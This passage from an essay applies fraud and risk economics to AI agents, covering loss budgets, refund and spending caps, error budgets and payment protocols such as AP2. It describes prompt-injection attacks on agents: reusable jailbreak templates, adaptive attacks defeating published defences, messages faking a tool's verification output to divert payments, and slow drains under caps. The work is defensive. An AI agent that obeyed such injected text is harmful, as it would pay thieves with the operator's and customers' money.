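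It is hard to say how much removing self-checkout helped. Dollar General later reported that shrinkage had fallen by 108 basis points in a year, but Retail Dive notes that it also fell in stores that had never had self-checkout. The company had made other changes at the same time, including selling fewer kinds of products.

Retailers that kept self-checkout seem to have learned to control their losses. Colin Peacock reported in 2023 that losses at ten large British retailers had risen by a third since 2018 (*UK Grocery sector reports a 33% increase in Unknown Loss (Shrink)*). Convenience Store (2026) reported that Hopkins's study found total losses no higher than in 2018. The two samples differ, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.

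### Card fraud and lost sales

Card networks lose a much smaller share of the money they handle. The Nilson Report, a trade publication, put worldwide card fraud at about $34 billion in 2023, or between 0.06% and 0.07% of spending. A 2024 joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put fraud on cards issued in the European Economic Area at about 0.03% by value in the first half of 2023. The rate was about ten times higher when the payee was outside the area, where European rules on checking the payer's identity may not apply.

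Most of this fraud is possible because paying by card is easy. Online, a card number works a bit like a password that the customer gives to every shop. In his 2022 essay *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, Patrick McKenzie says that governments, banks and businesses have kept such fraud possible on purpose. They could stop nearly all of it by vetting buyers before each purchase as thoroughly as a shop vets a new accountant, but then shops would sell very little.

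McKenzie argues that a fraud target of zero would be as silly as a marketing budget of zero, because every measure against fraud also affects honest customers. A shop can ask for a billing address and check it against the bank's records, but each extra field on a checkout form loses some sales. Requiring an account gives the shop a history to judge by, while guest checkout brings in more sales and more fraud. For risky orders, a shop can text a code to the buyer's phone or call them, which hurts organised fraudsters most because phone numbers and conversations cost them money.

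A seller's profit margin mostly determines how much fraud it should tolerate. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 orders of £100 each, and a proposed filter would block 40 fraudulent orders and 200 genuine ones. Each fraudulent order the shop accepts costs it what it paid for the goods, since it has to return the payment, and each genuine order it blocks costs it the profit on that sale.

| | Console seller, 10% margin | Software seller, 90% margin |
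|---|---|---|
| Saved on 40 blocked frauds | £3,600 | £400 |
| Lost on 200 blocked sales | £2,000 | £18,000 |
| Effect of the filter | £1,600 gain | £17,600 loss |

In general, if a seller's margin is m and the chance that an order is fraudulent is f, the expected profit from accepting it is

profit = price × (m − f)

so the seller should accept any order for which f is below m. A software company with a 90% margin would accept an order that was more likely than not to be fraudulent. This explains McKenzie's remark that such companies would tolerate fraud, on their riskiest orders, at levels unknown in the most corrupt places on earth. The formula leaves out dispute fees and the penalties that card networks impose on sellers with too many disputes, so real sellers stop earlier. McKenzie's low-margin example is a seller of Apple hardware, which might review every new order and hold a first-time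 buyer's goods until someone has spoken to the buyer.

Trusting regular customers more helps a thief who can impersonate one. McKenzie's later commentary, *Fraud levels are a policy choice*, describes Bob, a customer who has bought reliably for ten years, so nobody questions his order for $100,000. If someone has taken over Bob's email, the thief can place that order without being questioned. An agent that trusts known correspondents is open to the same attack.

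### Where the idea comes from

McKenzie credits his title to Dan Davies, whose book *Lying for Money* calls fraud "an equilibrium quantity" because how much a society chooses to spend on checking determines how much fraud it gets. Economists had worked out this reasoning decades earlier.

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) asks how many offences a society should permit. He adds up the costs,

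social loss = harm from offences + cost of catching offenders + cost of punishing them

and looks for the level of enforcement that makes the total smallest. Catching the last few offenders costs more than the harm they do, so the best number of offences is generally above zero. George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) adds that punishments have to rise with the offence. If the penalty for stealing $5 is as severe as the penalty for stealing $5,000, a thief might as well take the larger sum.

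Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) deals with services whose value the customer can't judge even afterwards, such as a car repair that may have been unnecessary. A second mechanic could check, but the check may cost more than the fraud it would uncover, so some fraud survives even when garages compete. Many tasks that operators give to agents are similar, because properly checking a long piece of research can take as long as doing it.

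These arguments apply only partly to agents. In Becker's model, enforcement also deters offenders, who weigh the chance and severity of punishment. Someone in another country who plants instructions on a web page runs little risk of punishment, so the agent's operator has to rely on making attacks fail or making them unprofitable.

Becker's model includes everyone's losses, while a firm choosing its own fraud rate counts only the losses it has to pay. McKenzie sees a role for regulation where firms "spend other people's risk budgets", and gives identity theft as an example. An operator whose agent handles customers' medical records is another example, because a leak would mostly harm the customers.

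### A limit that depends on the fraud rate

European law normally requires *strong customer authentication* for online payments, which means at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a payment firm may skip this step for payments it judges low-risk, up to an amount that depends on the firm's own fraud rate.

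| Largest payment that can skip the check | Highest fraud rate allowed, cards | Highest fraud rate allowed, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 13 basis points | 1.5 basis points |
| €250 | 6 basis points | 1 basis point |
| €500 | 1 basis point | 0.5 basis points |

Every quarter, the firm calculates its rate by dividing the value of fraudulent remote payments of that type by the total value of remote payments of that type. It must include fraud even if it recovered the money, and payments that went through the full check, so it can't improve its rate by choosing which payments to count. It must also analyse each payment as it happens, and cannot use the exemption if it finds warning signs such as unusual spending, malware or an abnormal location.

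A firm whose rate goes above the threshold must tell its regulator immediately. If the rate stays above it for two quarters in a row, the firm loses the exemption for payments of that size until it has brought the rate back down for a full quarter. The rule accepts some fraud and sets in advance what happens when a firm exceeds the limit. At the card thresholds, the expected fraud on a payment of the maximum size is 13, 15 and 5 cents respectively, so a firm can exempt larger payments only if its expected loss on each one stays at a few cents.

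Small operators would struggle to qualify under a similar rule for agents. By the rule of three, an operator with no compromises in 5,000 transactions can conclude only that its rate is probably below 6 basis points, which would barely qualify it for the middle band. It would need about 30,000 transactions without a compromise to qualify for the top band. Even then, its record would reflect only the attackers its agents had met so far, while a card firm's rate comes from a large and fairly steady population of thieves.

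Britain has moved in a similar direction for contactless payments, in which a customer taps a card without entering a code. For years every card had the same limit, most recently £100. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates payment firms, replaced it with a rule that lets each firm set its own limit as long as it keeps the risk of fraud low.

### Do the same conditions hold for agents?

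Shops and card networks can live with their losses because of some favourable conditions, though neither business meets all of them perfectly.

- Each loss is small compared with the business.
- Losses are mostly independent, so many of them add up to a predictable total.
- Someone can count the losses afterwards.
- The victim can often recover the money.
- Everyone knows in advance who bears the loss.

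A shoplifter can take only what fits in a bag or a trolley, but an agent can lose as much as its permissions allow, so its operator has to set a limit. This is fairly easy for refunds and purchases, where software can refuse anything above a set amount. It is much harder when the agent can delete files or read confidential ones, because the harm from one such action may be large and hard to value in money.

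Agents are least likely to meet the condition of independence. Suppose a firm's agents carry out a million tasks a year, each with a one in a thousand chance of compromise. If the compromises are independent, the firm should expect about 1,000 a year, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than 100. If a single attack works on every agent or on none, the average is still 1,000, but the firm will have, on average, 999 years without losses for each year in which all million tasks are compromised, and no annual budget can cover the losses from that year.

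Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. In Gray Swan's competition, one participant's template beat nine models but failed in about half the scenarios. Shops and card networks have correlated losses too. In Peacock's article, ECR's academic adviser, Professor Beck, lists copycat theft inspired by social media posts as one reason for rising losses. A single data breach can expose millions of card numbers. But shoplifters have to turn up in person and banks can cancel stolen numbers, whereas an attacker can email thousands of agents at almost no cost.

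Whether an operator can count its losses depends on the task. If an agent issues refunds, staff can compare them with the goods customers sent back, much as a shop counts its stock. Card payments have an even better check, because millions of cardholders read their statements and have a reason to complain. But when a document leaks, the owner still has the original and may never find out. Operators should therefore be most reluctant to accept a rate of compromise for agents that handle confidential information, since they could not tell whether they were keeping to it.

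Recovering what was stolen matters less than it might seem. Shops rarely get stolen goods back, but they can absorb the losses because they are small. Card payments are easier to reverse, but a reversal usually moves the loss from the cardholder to the merchant, and the thief keeps the goods. An agent's actions also vary in how easily they can be undone, from writing a draft that anyone can delete to sending a message that nobody can recall.

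A shop bears the loss of its own stock. Card rules pass the loss from most online fraud from the cardholder to the bank and then to the merchant, and courts are rarely needed. There is no equally settled arrangement for losses caused by agents. An operator can choose to absorb wrongful refunds, but it can't accept a loss of privacy on its customers' behalf.

Refund agents with firm limits therefore come close to meeting all of these conditions except independence. Agents with wide access to email and files fail most of them.

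The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* rejects the comparison between prompt injection and human scams. Scams exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, and firms can train people to resist them, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models that only developers can fix. On this view, OpenAI's comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least implies that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

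Budgeting for losses is still possible despite the technical difference. Card fraud also exploits a technical weakness, the reusable card number, and the payments industry absorbed the losses for decades while it added security codes, chips and stronger authentication. The Decoder's argument about responsibility is stronger. Society tolerated card fraud partly because cardholders paid for little of it, and the banks and merchants that paid for the rest could also improve the system. Card fraud is therefore only a partial precedent for an AI company that leaves its users with the losses.

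The Decoder also calls agents unfit for transactions because more than 30% of targeted attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Newer models do better, and that figure is an attack success rate, which covers only attempted attacks. Card networks divide fraud by all payments, the vast majority of which involve no thief, so the comparable figure for agents is the compromise rate across all transactions. For a refund agent, that rate could be tolerably low even if a determined attacker often succeeded.

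## How large should a loss budget be?

An operator can turn a compromise rate into money by multiplying four numbers:

expected loss = tasks × share attacked × attack success rate × loss per success

Suppose a shop's agent handles 100,000 customer conversations a month and can refund up to $100 without approval. If 0.5% of the conversations are attempts to cheat the shop and 2% of those succeed, the shop faces 500 attacks a month, of which 10 succeed. If each successful attacker takes the full $100, the shop loses $1,000 a month, or one cent per conversation. The figures are illustrative, though 2% is within the range of laboratory results.

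Halving any of the four numbers halves the loss, but the shop controls some of them much more than others. Strangers decide how often to attack, and the success rate depends mostly on the model's developer. The shop largely chooses the loss per successful attack, because it sets the cap. Of the numbers that look uncertain, this is the only one the shop can know in advance.

The loss budget should be somewhat larger than the expected loss, since the number of successful attacks varies by chance. If attackers act independently and succeed 10 times a month on average, the shop would lose more than $1,000 in about two months out of five. It would lose more than $1,500 in about one month in twenty, so $1,500 is a reasonable budget for an ordinary month.

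### When to loosen a limit

The shop still has to decide whether $100 is the right cap. It should loosen a limit as long as doing so would add more benefit than expected loss, and tighten it otherwise.

Suppose customers make 500 honest requests a month for refunds between $100 and $200, and a person reviews each one at a cost of $8. Raising the cap to $200 saves $4,000 in reviews. It also lets the ten successful thieves take another $100 each, which adds at most $1,000 to the loss, so the shop should raise the cap. Raising it again to $300 might save only 100 more reviews, worth $800, and add as much as $1,000 more in losses, so the shop should stop at $200.

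At the higher cap, the shop loses up to twice as much to thieves but is still at least $3,000 a month better off. A manager who had first fixed the loss budget at $1,500 would have rejected that cap. The business should therefore choose its limits first and set the ordinary loss budget from them, as long as it can bear the resulting losses.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to single actions. A person should step in when the expected loss avoided is at least as large as the extra cost of stepping in. For a $200 refund and an $8 review, the review pays if the chance of fraud is above 4%, assuming the reviewer catches every fraud. If the reviewer catches only half, the threshold is 8%. The shop could therefore do better than a single cap by reviewing suspicious requests of moderate size and letting unremarkable large ones through.

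Xu and colleagues tried selective review on 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents, and it cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. They used written rules to assign a dollar loss to what each agent did, because no insurer has a long history of claims for agents. This is decent evidence that a few well-chosen reviews can remove much of the danger, but the 72% figure depends on those rules.

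### Three bad days

So far we have assumed that each attack is independent and has a 2% chance of success. Now suppose a thief finds a phrasing that works 80% of the time and sends it 500 times a day for three days before anyone at the shop notices. The agent stays within its $100 cap on each refund but pays out 400 wrongful refunds a day, or $40,000. The shop loses $120,000 in total, as much as it would ordinarily lose in ten years.

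If honest customers receive about $4,000 a day in automatic refunds, capping the total at $6,000 a day allows for busier days and limits the loss over three days to $18,000.

The daily cap applies to thieves and customers alike, though. If both groups' requests arrive evenly through the day, approved refunds total $44,000 against a cap of $6,000, which is reached after a little over three hours. Honest customers get about $550 of their $4,000, and the rest of them wait for a person to review their requests. The thief's blocked requests join the same queue, and reviewing them costs the shop about $2,800 a day. The delays and expense might be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the shop.

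*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) found the same trade-off in a simulation with no thief. Fifty purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, and their firm tolerates $250,000 of unprotected exposure over a trading day. A supplier's price alert gives all of them a good reason to buy at once. Every order passes its own check, but the fleet's exposure averages 2.4 times the tolerated amount. Ten agents stay within the limit, while a thousand reach 48 times the limit.

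Mohammadi proposes a shared budget from which the loss likely to remain after any recovery is deducted for each order. An order is refused if the budget can't cover that loss. This kept exposure within the limit in all 300 runs, but let through only 14% of the orders in the rush. The factor of 48 is partly a result of the set-up, in which the firm's tolerance stays at $250,000 while the fleet grows a hundredfold. But a firm that adds agents without revisiting its total limit would be in the same position.

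The possibility of a burst also affects the earlier decision to raise the refund cap. Without a daily cap, raising the refund cap to $200 would double the loss from a three-day burst to $240,000. If such a burst has a 1% chance in any month, the extra $120,000 adds $1,200 a month to the expected loss. The higher refund cap still pays on average at that probability, but it would not if the chance were above 2.5%.

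A daily cap makes the decision easier, because a firm limit on the total lets the shop be more generous with each refund. The extra 500 refunds, at an average of $150, come to $2,500 a day, so the shop would raise the daily cap from $6,000 to $8,500 to keep the same headroom. The worst three days would then cost $25,500 instead of $18,000. At a 1% chance a month, the extra $7,500 adds only $75 to the expected monthly loss.

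The ordinary budget should therefore be based on average losses, and the limits on exposure. Here the exposure is the daily cap multiplied by three days, or $18,000, which the shop can calculate without knowing the chance of a burst. If it could not survive losing that much, it needs to lower the cap or notice a burst sooner.

### Why compromises arrive together

The 80% phrasing is an assumption, but a plausible one. Dziemian and colleagues report that when Gray Swan replayed successful attacks from its competition on the models they had originally beaten, the attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. Yet attackers had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 in only 0.5% of their attempts. A low average can therefore result from many attacks that fail and a few that work reliably. An operator whose agent faces strangers improvising attacks will see a success rate near the average,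 while one whose agent faces a copied attack may see the agent fail most of the time. In the competition, successes against two of the models rose sharply when participants discovered templates they could reuse.

*Correlated compromise* means that many agents fail together because one attack works on all of them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a flaw at one of them could reach a large part of the economy. (Trout's employer insures AI risks, which gives it both a reason to understand them and a reason to stress them.)

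Trout and colleagues also list things that make a general failure less likely. Each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, most application developers keep a second provider ready, and vendors replace or patch their software quickly. Prompt injections that spread from agent to agent have so far appeared only in demonstrations. But a second provider is more useful in an outage than in an attack, because everyone notices an outage, while an operator may not notice a successful attack and so may have no reason to switch.

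Correlation between losses removes most of the benefit of pooling them. A company that covers 1,000 shops like the one above, each with a 1% monthly chance of a $120,000 burst, would have an expected loss of $2,200 per shop per month. If the bursts are independent, the average loss per shop will usually be within a few hundred dollars of that figure (the standard deviation is about $380), and adding more shops would make the average vary even less.

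If a single attack hits every shop or none, the expected loss is still $2,200, but the standard deviation is about $11,900 and stays there however many shops join. Xu and colleagues give the general formula. As the pool grows,

variance of the average loss → q × (1 − q) × (loss in a shared failure − ordinary loss)²

where q is the chance of a shared failure and both losses are averages. The number of shops does not appear in it. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon makes the point with larger sums in Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*. Insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's agent, he says, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure further up the supply chain.

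### Measuring the tail

A distribution of losses has a *heavy tail* when rare, very large losses make up much of the total. Suppose that 999 compromises in 1,000 cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million. The average is about $1,100. An operator with 120 compromises a year would have a million-dollar loss about once every eight years, and has a 70% chance of having none in the first three. Until the first one happens, the average loss in its records would be $100, about one-eleventh of the true average.

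Trout and colleagues see signs that AI losses are moving in this direction. They estimate that reported AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, while the largest losses from a single incident seemed to grow. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and their index includes many kinds of harm besides compromise. But one would expect this pattern if agents make fewer mistakes and operators respond by trusting them with more.

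Banks use two measures for unusually large losses. *Value at risk* is the loss that a firm will exceed only a given share of the time, such as one month in twenty. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss in those worst months. The table shows both for the shop with the $100 refund cap, again assuming a 1% monthly chance of the three-day burst.

| Monthly loss | No daily cap | $6,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|
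| Expected loss | $2,200 | $1,180 |
| Value at risk, worst 5% of months | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% of months | $25,600 | $5,200 |

Value at risk is the same in both columns. It marks where the worst 5% of months begin and doesn't measure how bad those months get, so bursts, which happen in 1% of months, don't affect it. A manager who relied on it would see no reason to install the daily cap, even though the cap cuts expected shortfall by four-fifths.

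The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, changed measures for this reason in January 2016. It replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its rules on trading losses to capture "tail risk". The Bank for International Settlements' *Revised market risk framework* (2017) explains that weaknesses in the earlier rules left banks with far too little capital against their trading positions before the financial crisis.

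Expected shortfall still depends on a guess about how often disasters happen. If the monthly chance of a burst were 0.5% instead of 1%, the $25,600 would fall to about $13,700, and no shop has the data to tell which figure is right. Expected shortfall is useful for deciding how much money to keep in reserve. Xu and colleagues, for example, price insurance as the expected loss plus a charge proportional to expected shortfall. Exposure is the safer guide for setting limits because it requires no probabilities.

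*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea inside a single task, giving an agent one risk budget for all its steps. Before each step, the software samples several possible outcomes, gives the worst ones the most weight, and checks the result against the remaining budget, so a risky early step leaves less of the budget for later ones. This cut the success rate of indirect injections against Llama 3 70B, an older open model, from 45.5% to 14%. Against Qwen2 72B, the rate fell only from 23.8% to 17.1%, and a simpler defence did almost as well, at 17.5%.

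Pan and colleagues measure their budget in risk scores, which come partly from fixed rules and partly from a language model, so an attack that looks harmless will use up too little of the budget. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a similar scheme that is closer to insurance. Software prices each action and, if a reserve can't cover the price, replaces the action with a safer one or refers it to a person. The protection in both schemes depends on how accurately they score or price actions.

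### How much to spend on prevention

Expected loss also limits how much prevention is worth buying. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and let L be the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that an attack occurs. The expected loss is then v × L. Spending an amount z lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v), and each further dollar helps less than the one before. The firm wants to maximise

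net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

and should stop where one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

In one of their numerical cases, L is $400,000, every attack succeeds without extra protection, and the first $100,000 of spending halves the chance of success. That reduces the expected loss by $200,000. A second $100,000 would lower the chance from a half to a third, reducing the expected loss by only about $67,000 more. The best choice is therefore to spend $100,000 and accept an expected loss of $200,000. The same calculation sets both the prevention budget and the loss budget, which in this case is twice as large.

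Gordon and Loeb examined two broad families of functions for S, and in both the best amount to spend never exceeded 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For the shop's ordinary losses of $12,000 a year, that limit would be about $4,400. Including a 1% monthly chance of an uncapped burst raises the expected loss to $26,400 a year and the limit to about $9,700.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% ceiling holds in general, and it does not. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs a case within their assumptions where the best level of spending approaches 50% of the expected loss, and one close to 100% after relaxing a technical condition. For example, if $99 would eliminate an expected loss of $100, and any smaller sum would achieve almost nothing, the firm should pay the $99. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians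 Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended Gordon and Loeb's results to many other functions, so 37% remains a fair rule of thumb for protection that improves gradually.

The model's assumptions fit agents less well. It assumes that a firm is indifferent between a certain loss of $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing $100,000. This is reasonable only for losses the firm can easily survive, and Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic ones. They also assume a single threat in a single period, no fixed costs, and no correlation between the risks to different sets of information. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the theory to attacks that come in clusters, as attacks on agents probably will.

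The biggest mismatch is that spending in the model can only make attacks less likely to succeed, while an agent's operator can also reduce what a successful attack is worth, often much more cheaply. The daily cap cut the cost of the burst from $120,000 to $18,000 without making the agent harder to fool. Gordon and Loeb also found that, in one of their two families, it isn't worth spending anything to protect extremely vulnerable information, because the money barely reduces the chance of a breach. Similarly, if almost any attacker can beat an agent, it may make more sense to narrow its permissions than to improve its filters.

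### When the budget runs out

A loss budget is only a forecast unless it includes a stated response for when the money runs out. Google's engineers use a well-tested model called the *error budget*, which limits how often an online service may fail. Google's *Embracing Risk* argues that perfect reliability is the wrong target, because each improvement costs more than the last and users eventually stop noticing. In its example, a service with $1 million in revenue could raise the share of requests it answers from 99.9% to 99.99%. The improvement is worth $900, so the company should make it only if it costs less than that.

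A 99.9% reliability target allows 0.1% of requests to fail. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) applies this to a service that receives a million requests in four weeks, giving it a budget of 1,000 failures. While the service stays within budget, its developers can release new features. If it has exceeded the budget over the preceding four weeks, they halt all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and address the root cause. The chief technology officer settles any disagreement about the figures.

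The arrangement works because both sides accept the budget in advance. Developers want to release quickly and reliability engineers want to slow them down, so without a budget the better negotiator would win. Google measures with a monitoring system that belongs to neither side, and notes that the arrangement depends on someone having the authority to stop releases. For agents, the person who can tighten the limits should not be the one whose results depend on automating more refunds.

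Google Cloud (2018) calls a complete freeze "a last-resort action". It describes a policy under which teams first get automatic alerts, then ask the developers for help, and block releases only when the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause. Some teams watch the *burn rate*, which Real Python's *Error budget* defines as the speed at which a service uses up its budget. A team that has used half of a month's budget in two days has a problem, even though half remains.

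For the shop with a $100 refund cap, a $6,000 daily cap and a $1,500 monthly budget, a rule along these lines might be:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Four confirmed wrongful refunds in one day | A person approves every refund until staff have looked for a common phrasing |
| More than $300 lost to one phrasing within a month | Staff investigate and fix at least one cause |
| More than $1,500 lost within a month | A person approves refunds above $25 until the total for the past month is back under $1,500 |
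| Any leak of customers' data | The agent stops at once, whatever remains of the budget |

At the ordinary rate of ten a month, four wrongful refunds would fall on the same day by chance only about once in seven years. In the three-day burst, the agent would pay four thieves in the first 15 minutes. The alarm would therefore be quick and rarely false, as long as someone confirms wrongful refunds soon after they happen. The last row follows a distinction in *Embracing Risk*. A contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures can stay online while engineers repair it, but Google would consider shutting it down if it showed one user's private contacts to another.

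Google freezes releases because changes to its software cause about 70% of its outages. Thieves cause the shop's losses and would carry on during a freeze, so the shop has to reduce what the agent can do instead. Thurgood's policy also lets a team keep working on new features if a company-wide network problem caused the failures. But the shop should tighten its limits even when the model's supplier is at fault, because the losses continue whoever is to blame.

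A rule that reacts to losses cannot replace the caps. Mohammadi also tested a circuit breaker that stopped the whole fleet once observed losses reached the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when they were observed instantly, and at 2.2 times when observation lagged by the length of the buying rush. Without a daily cap, the shop would overshoot its budget by more. If its staff learned of wrongful refunds a day late, it would lose $40,000 before a $1,500 budget triggered a stop.

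### Attackers who learn the limit

A serious objection to this arithmetic is that it treats the number of attacks and their success rate as fixed, when attackers choose both after looking at the limits. A shop that lets its agent refund up to $100 without review will receive many requests for $99. This is Dan Davies's point that fraud is an equilibrium, which Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* calls the most important idea in his book.

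At a 2% success rate, an attempt on an agent with a $100 cap earns a thief $2 on average. If a fake account and the time to use it cost $3, the attack loses money. Raising the cap to $200 raises the average take to $4 and makes the attack profitable, so the number of attacks may not stay at 500, as the earlier calculation assumed. If it rose to 1,250, the shop would lose $5,000 a month instead of $1,000, and the additional $4,000 would cancel the saving on reviews. Under the marginal rule, the higher cap is therefore a good decision only if the number of attacks stays below two and a half times its current level. An operator can check this by raising the cap in small steps and counting attacks after each one.

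Success rates also rise when attackers adapt. Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Stock attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against two of the defences, which mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text. Adapted attacks succeeded against the same two more than 95% of the time. At a 95% success rate, the shop's 500 attacks a month would cost it $47,500.

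McKenzie observes that companies find trade-offs over fraud very difficult to discuss openly, since no chief executive wants to defend a tolerated amount of crime. Few would therefore publish their limits, but secrecy helps only a little, because a thief can discover a refund cap by asking for $150, then $120, then $100. An operator should assume that attackers know its limits and check that the limits work anyway.

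A cap on total refunds passes that test against a thief in a hurry, who can't take more than $6,000 a day however well the thief words the requests. A patient thief is harder to stop. Honest refunds use about $4,000 of the cap, so someone who takes a little under $2,000 a day will rarely reach it or inconvenience a customer. Over a month that comes to almost $60,000, forty times the loss budget, even though every limit has worked. The shop would find the theft only by counting, for instance by comparing refunds with the goods customers sent back. It has to count often enough that it can afford to lose the unused part of the cap, about $2,000 a day, for every day between counts.

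## How are spending caps built, and how do they fail?

The four common kinds of spending cap include a limit on each refund and a limit on the day's total. An operator usually needs several at once, because no single kind covers every case.

| Cap | What it limits | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | The size of one payment | Many small payments |
| Per period | The total for a day or a month | A steady drain just under the total |
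| Per payee | Who can receive money, and how much each can receive | Overcharging by an approved payee |
| Per session | The total for one task or conversation | The same theft again in a new session |

Suppose an agent buys office supplies from 12 approved suppliers. It can pay up to $100 at a time, $200 a day to any one supplier, and $500 a day in total. A thief who isn't on the list gets nothing, and a dishonest supplier who manipulates the agent gets at most $200 a day. Someone who only wants to waste the firm's money can make the agent place up to $500 of useless orders a day. Without the cap on total daily spending, they could waste $2,400 a day. If an employee asks for toner that costs about $80, a session cap of $90 limits the loss from a manipulation during that task.

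A vendor can back spending caps with its own money. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that pays the user from the vendor's deposit if an agent exceeds a per-payment cap or a cumulative limit.

### Why a cap has to sit outside the model

Software outside the model has to enforce a spending cap, because a cap written into the agent's instructions is only text in the conversation, which the model may fail to follow. Even then, the cap fails if the agent can change or bypass it, so the agent should have no access to the cap's settings or to the keys that authorise payments.

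Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, measured how much an outside check adds. Between March and August 2026, members of the public competed for a $6,500 prize pool by trying to talk a payment agent at a simulated bank into sending money it should not. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attacks against 14 models. In one version of the bank, every transfer a model requested went ahead, while in the other, software first checked each request against a written policy with five levels.

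| Level | What the policy allows | Runs with a payment request, no check | Requests the check refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any recipient, up to $50,000 | 10.9% | 16 of 1,928 |
| 2 | Three recipients, up to $2,500 | 3.0% | 106 of 683 |
| 3 | One recipient, up to $500, with a daily cap | 0.1% | 2 of 6 |
| 4 | One recipient, up to $1,000, with caps and an audit code | 79.4% | 79 of 24,951 |
| 5 | No payments at all | 25.3% | 9,385 of 9,385 |

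The percentages don't show which policy is hardest to attack, because each level used different attacks and instructions. At Level 4, the instructions were to pay one particular address when a request had the right paperwork, and models mostly did. At Level 5, the instructions were to call the transfer tool, with a note that a guard would intercept the call, so that level tests only the guard.

At Levels 2 to 4, where the policy allows some recipients and forbids others, money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs (0.18%) without the check. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 runs. Payments still succeeded in 25,370 of those runs, so the check was not blocking everything.

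In 112 of the 140 failures, attackers used the same trick: they typed a message that imitated the output of the bank's tool for verifying recipients, so the conversation seemed to show that the bank had already approved the recipient. This worked on 7 of the 14 models. It had no effect on the check, which ignores the conversation and compares the actual recipient with the list.

A working list of approved recipients should score zero on this test, so the zero mainly confirms that the software worked. A bigger danger in practice is a mistake in the policy, such as a wrong address on the list. The experiment is also much better evidence for recipient lists than for limits on amounts. Of the 187 requests the check refused at Levels 2 to 4, 148 named a forbidden recipient and only 13 exceeded a limit. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, but has published the data so others can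 recount the results.

Every payment that went through followed a message from an attacker, and Uchibeke does not judge whether any of these payments was legitimate. An attacker who can't receive the money may still be able to make an agent pay an approved supplier too early, or for goods that nobody ordered. A payee list can't prevent this, so caps on amounts have to limit the damage.

### One purchase, from instruction to payment

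Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) carries a user's limits from the original instruction to the payment in *mandates*, which are digitally signed statements of what someone has approved. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks a shopping agent to buy a coffee subscription from a shop called Bean & Byte, for at most $25, by Friday. Under AP2, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

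1. The user approves an *open mandate* on a screen that the agent doesn't control. It lists the shops that the agent may pay and the range of amounts.
2. The agent chooses the subscription, and a *checkout mandate* ties the purchase to that cart.
3. The agent signs a *payment mandate* with its own key.
4. The user's wallet signs the payment itself, and a payment service submits it.

The limits can be dropped at the last step, when the agent pays. Google's sample code supports payment in USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar, through a protocol called x402. The shop's server replies to the agent with a demand for payment, and the wallet signs a transfer using the recipient and amount in that demand. A service called a *facilitator* then verifies the payment and records it on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

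The facilitator compares the payment with the shop's demand but does not receive the user's mandate. If a dishonest shop demands payment to a different address, the payment will still match the demand. You et al. ran the facilitator's checks on 780 signed payments that broke the user's mandate. The checks accepted 120 of them when the demand matched the mandate, and 690 when a dishonest shop had written the demand. The remedy is to compare the payment with the mandate, either in the wallet before it signs or at the facilitator.

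A *virtual card* can do a similar job on the card networks. The operator asks a bank or payments company for a card number that only the agent will use, with its own spending limit and often an expiry date and a restriction to one shop. When the agent enters the number at checkout, the shop asks the issuer to approve the charge. The issuer declines any charge that breaks the rules, regardless of what the agent has read on a web page.

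For the coffee order, the operator could limit the card to $25, restrict it to Bean & Byte and have it expire on Friday, which would also stop the subscription from renewing without approval. A card that allowed $25 a month with no expiry date could cost $300 over a year. Blockchain permissions have the same problem. As You and colleagues point out, a daily allowance that lasts a week permits seven times the displayed amount.

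OpenAI and Stripe's draft Agentic Commerce Protocol and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol together cover card-based checkout and agent identification. Identification helps a shop recognise a customer's genuine agent, but it cannot replace a spending cap, because a manipulated agent still has its genuine identity.

### A permit that outlives its deadline

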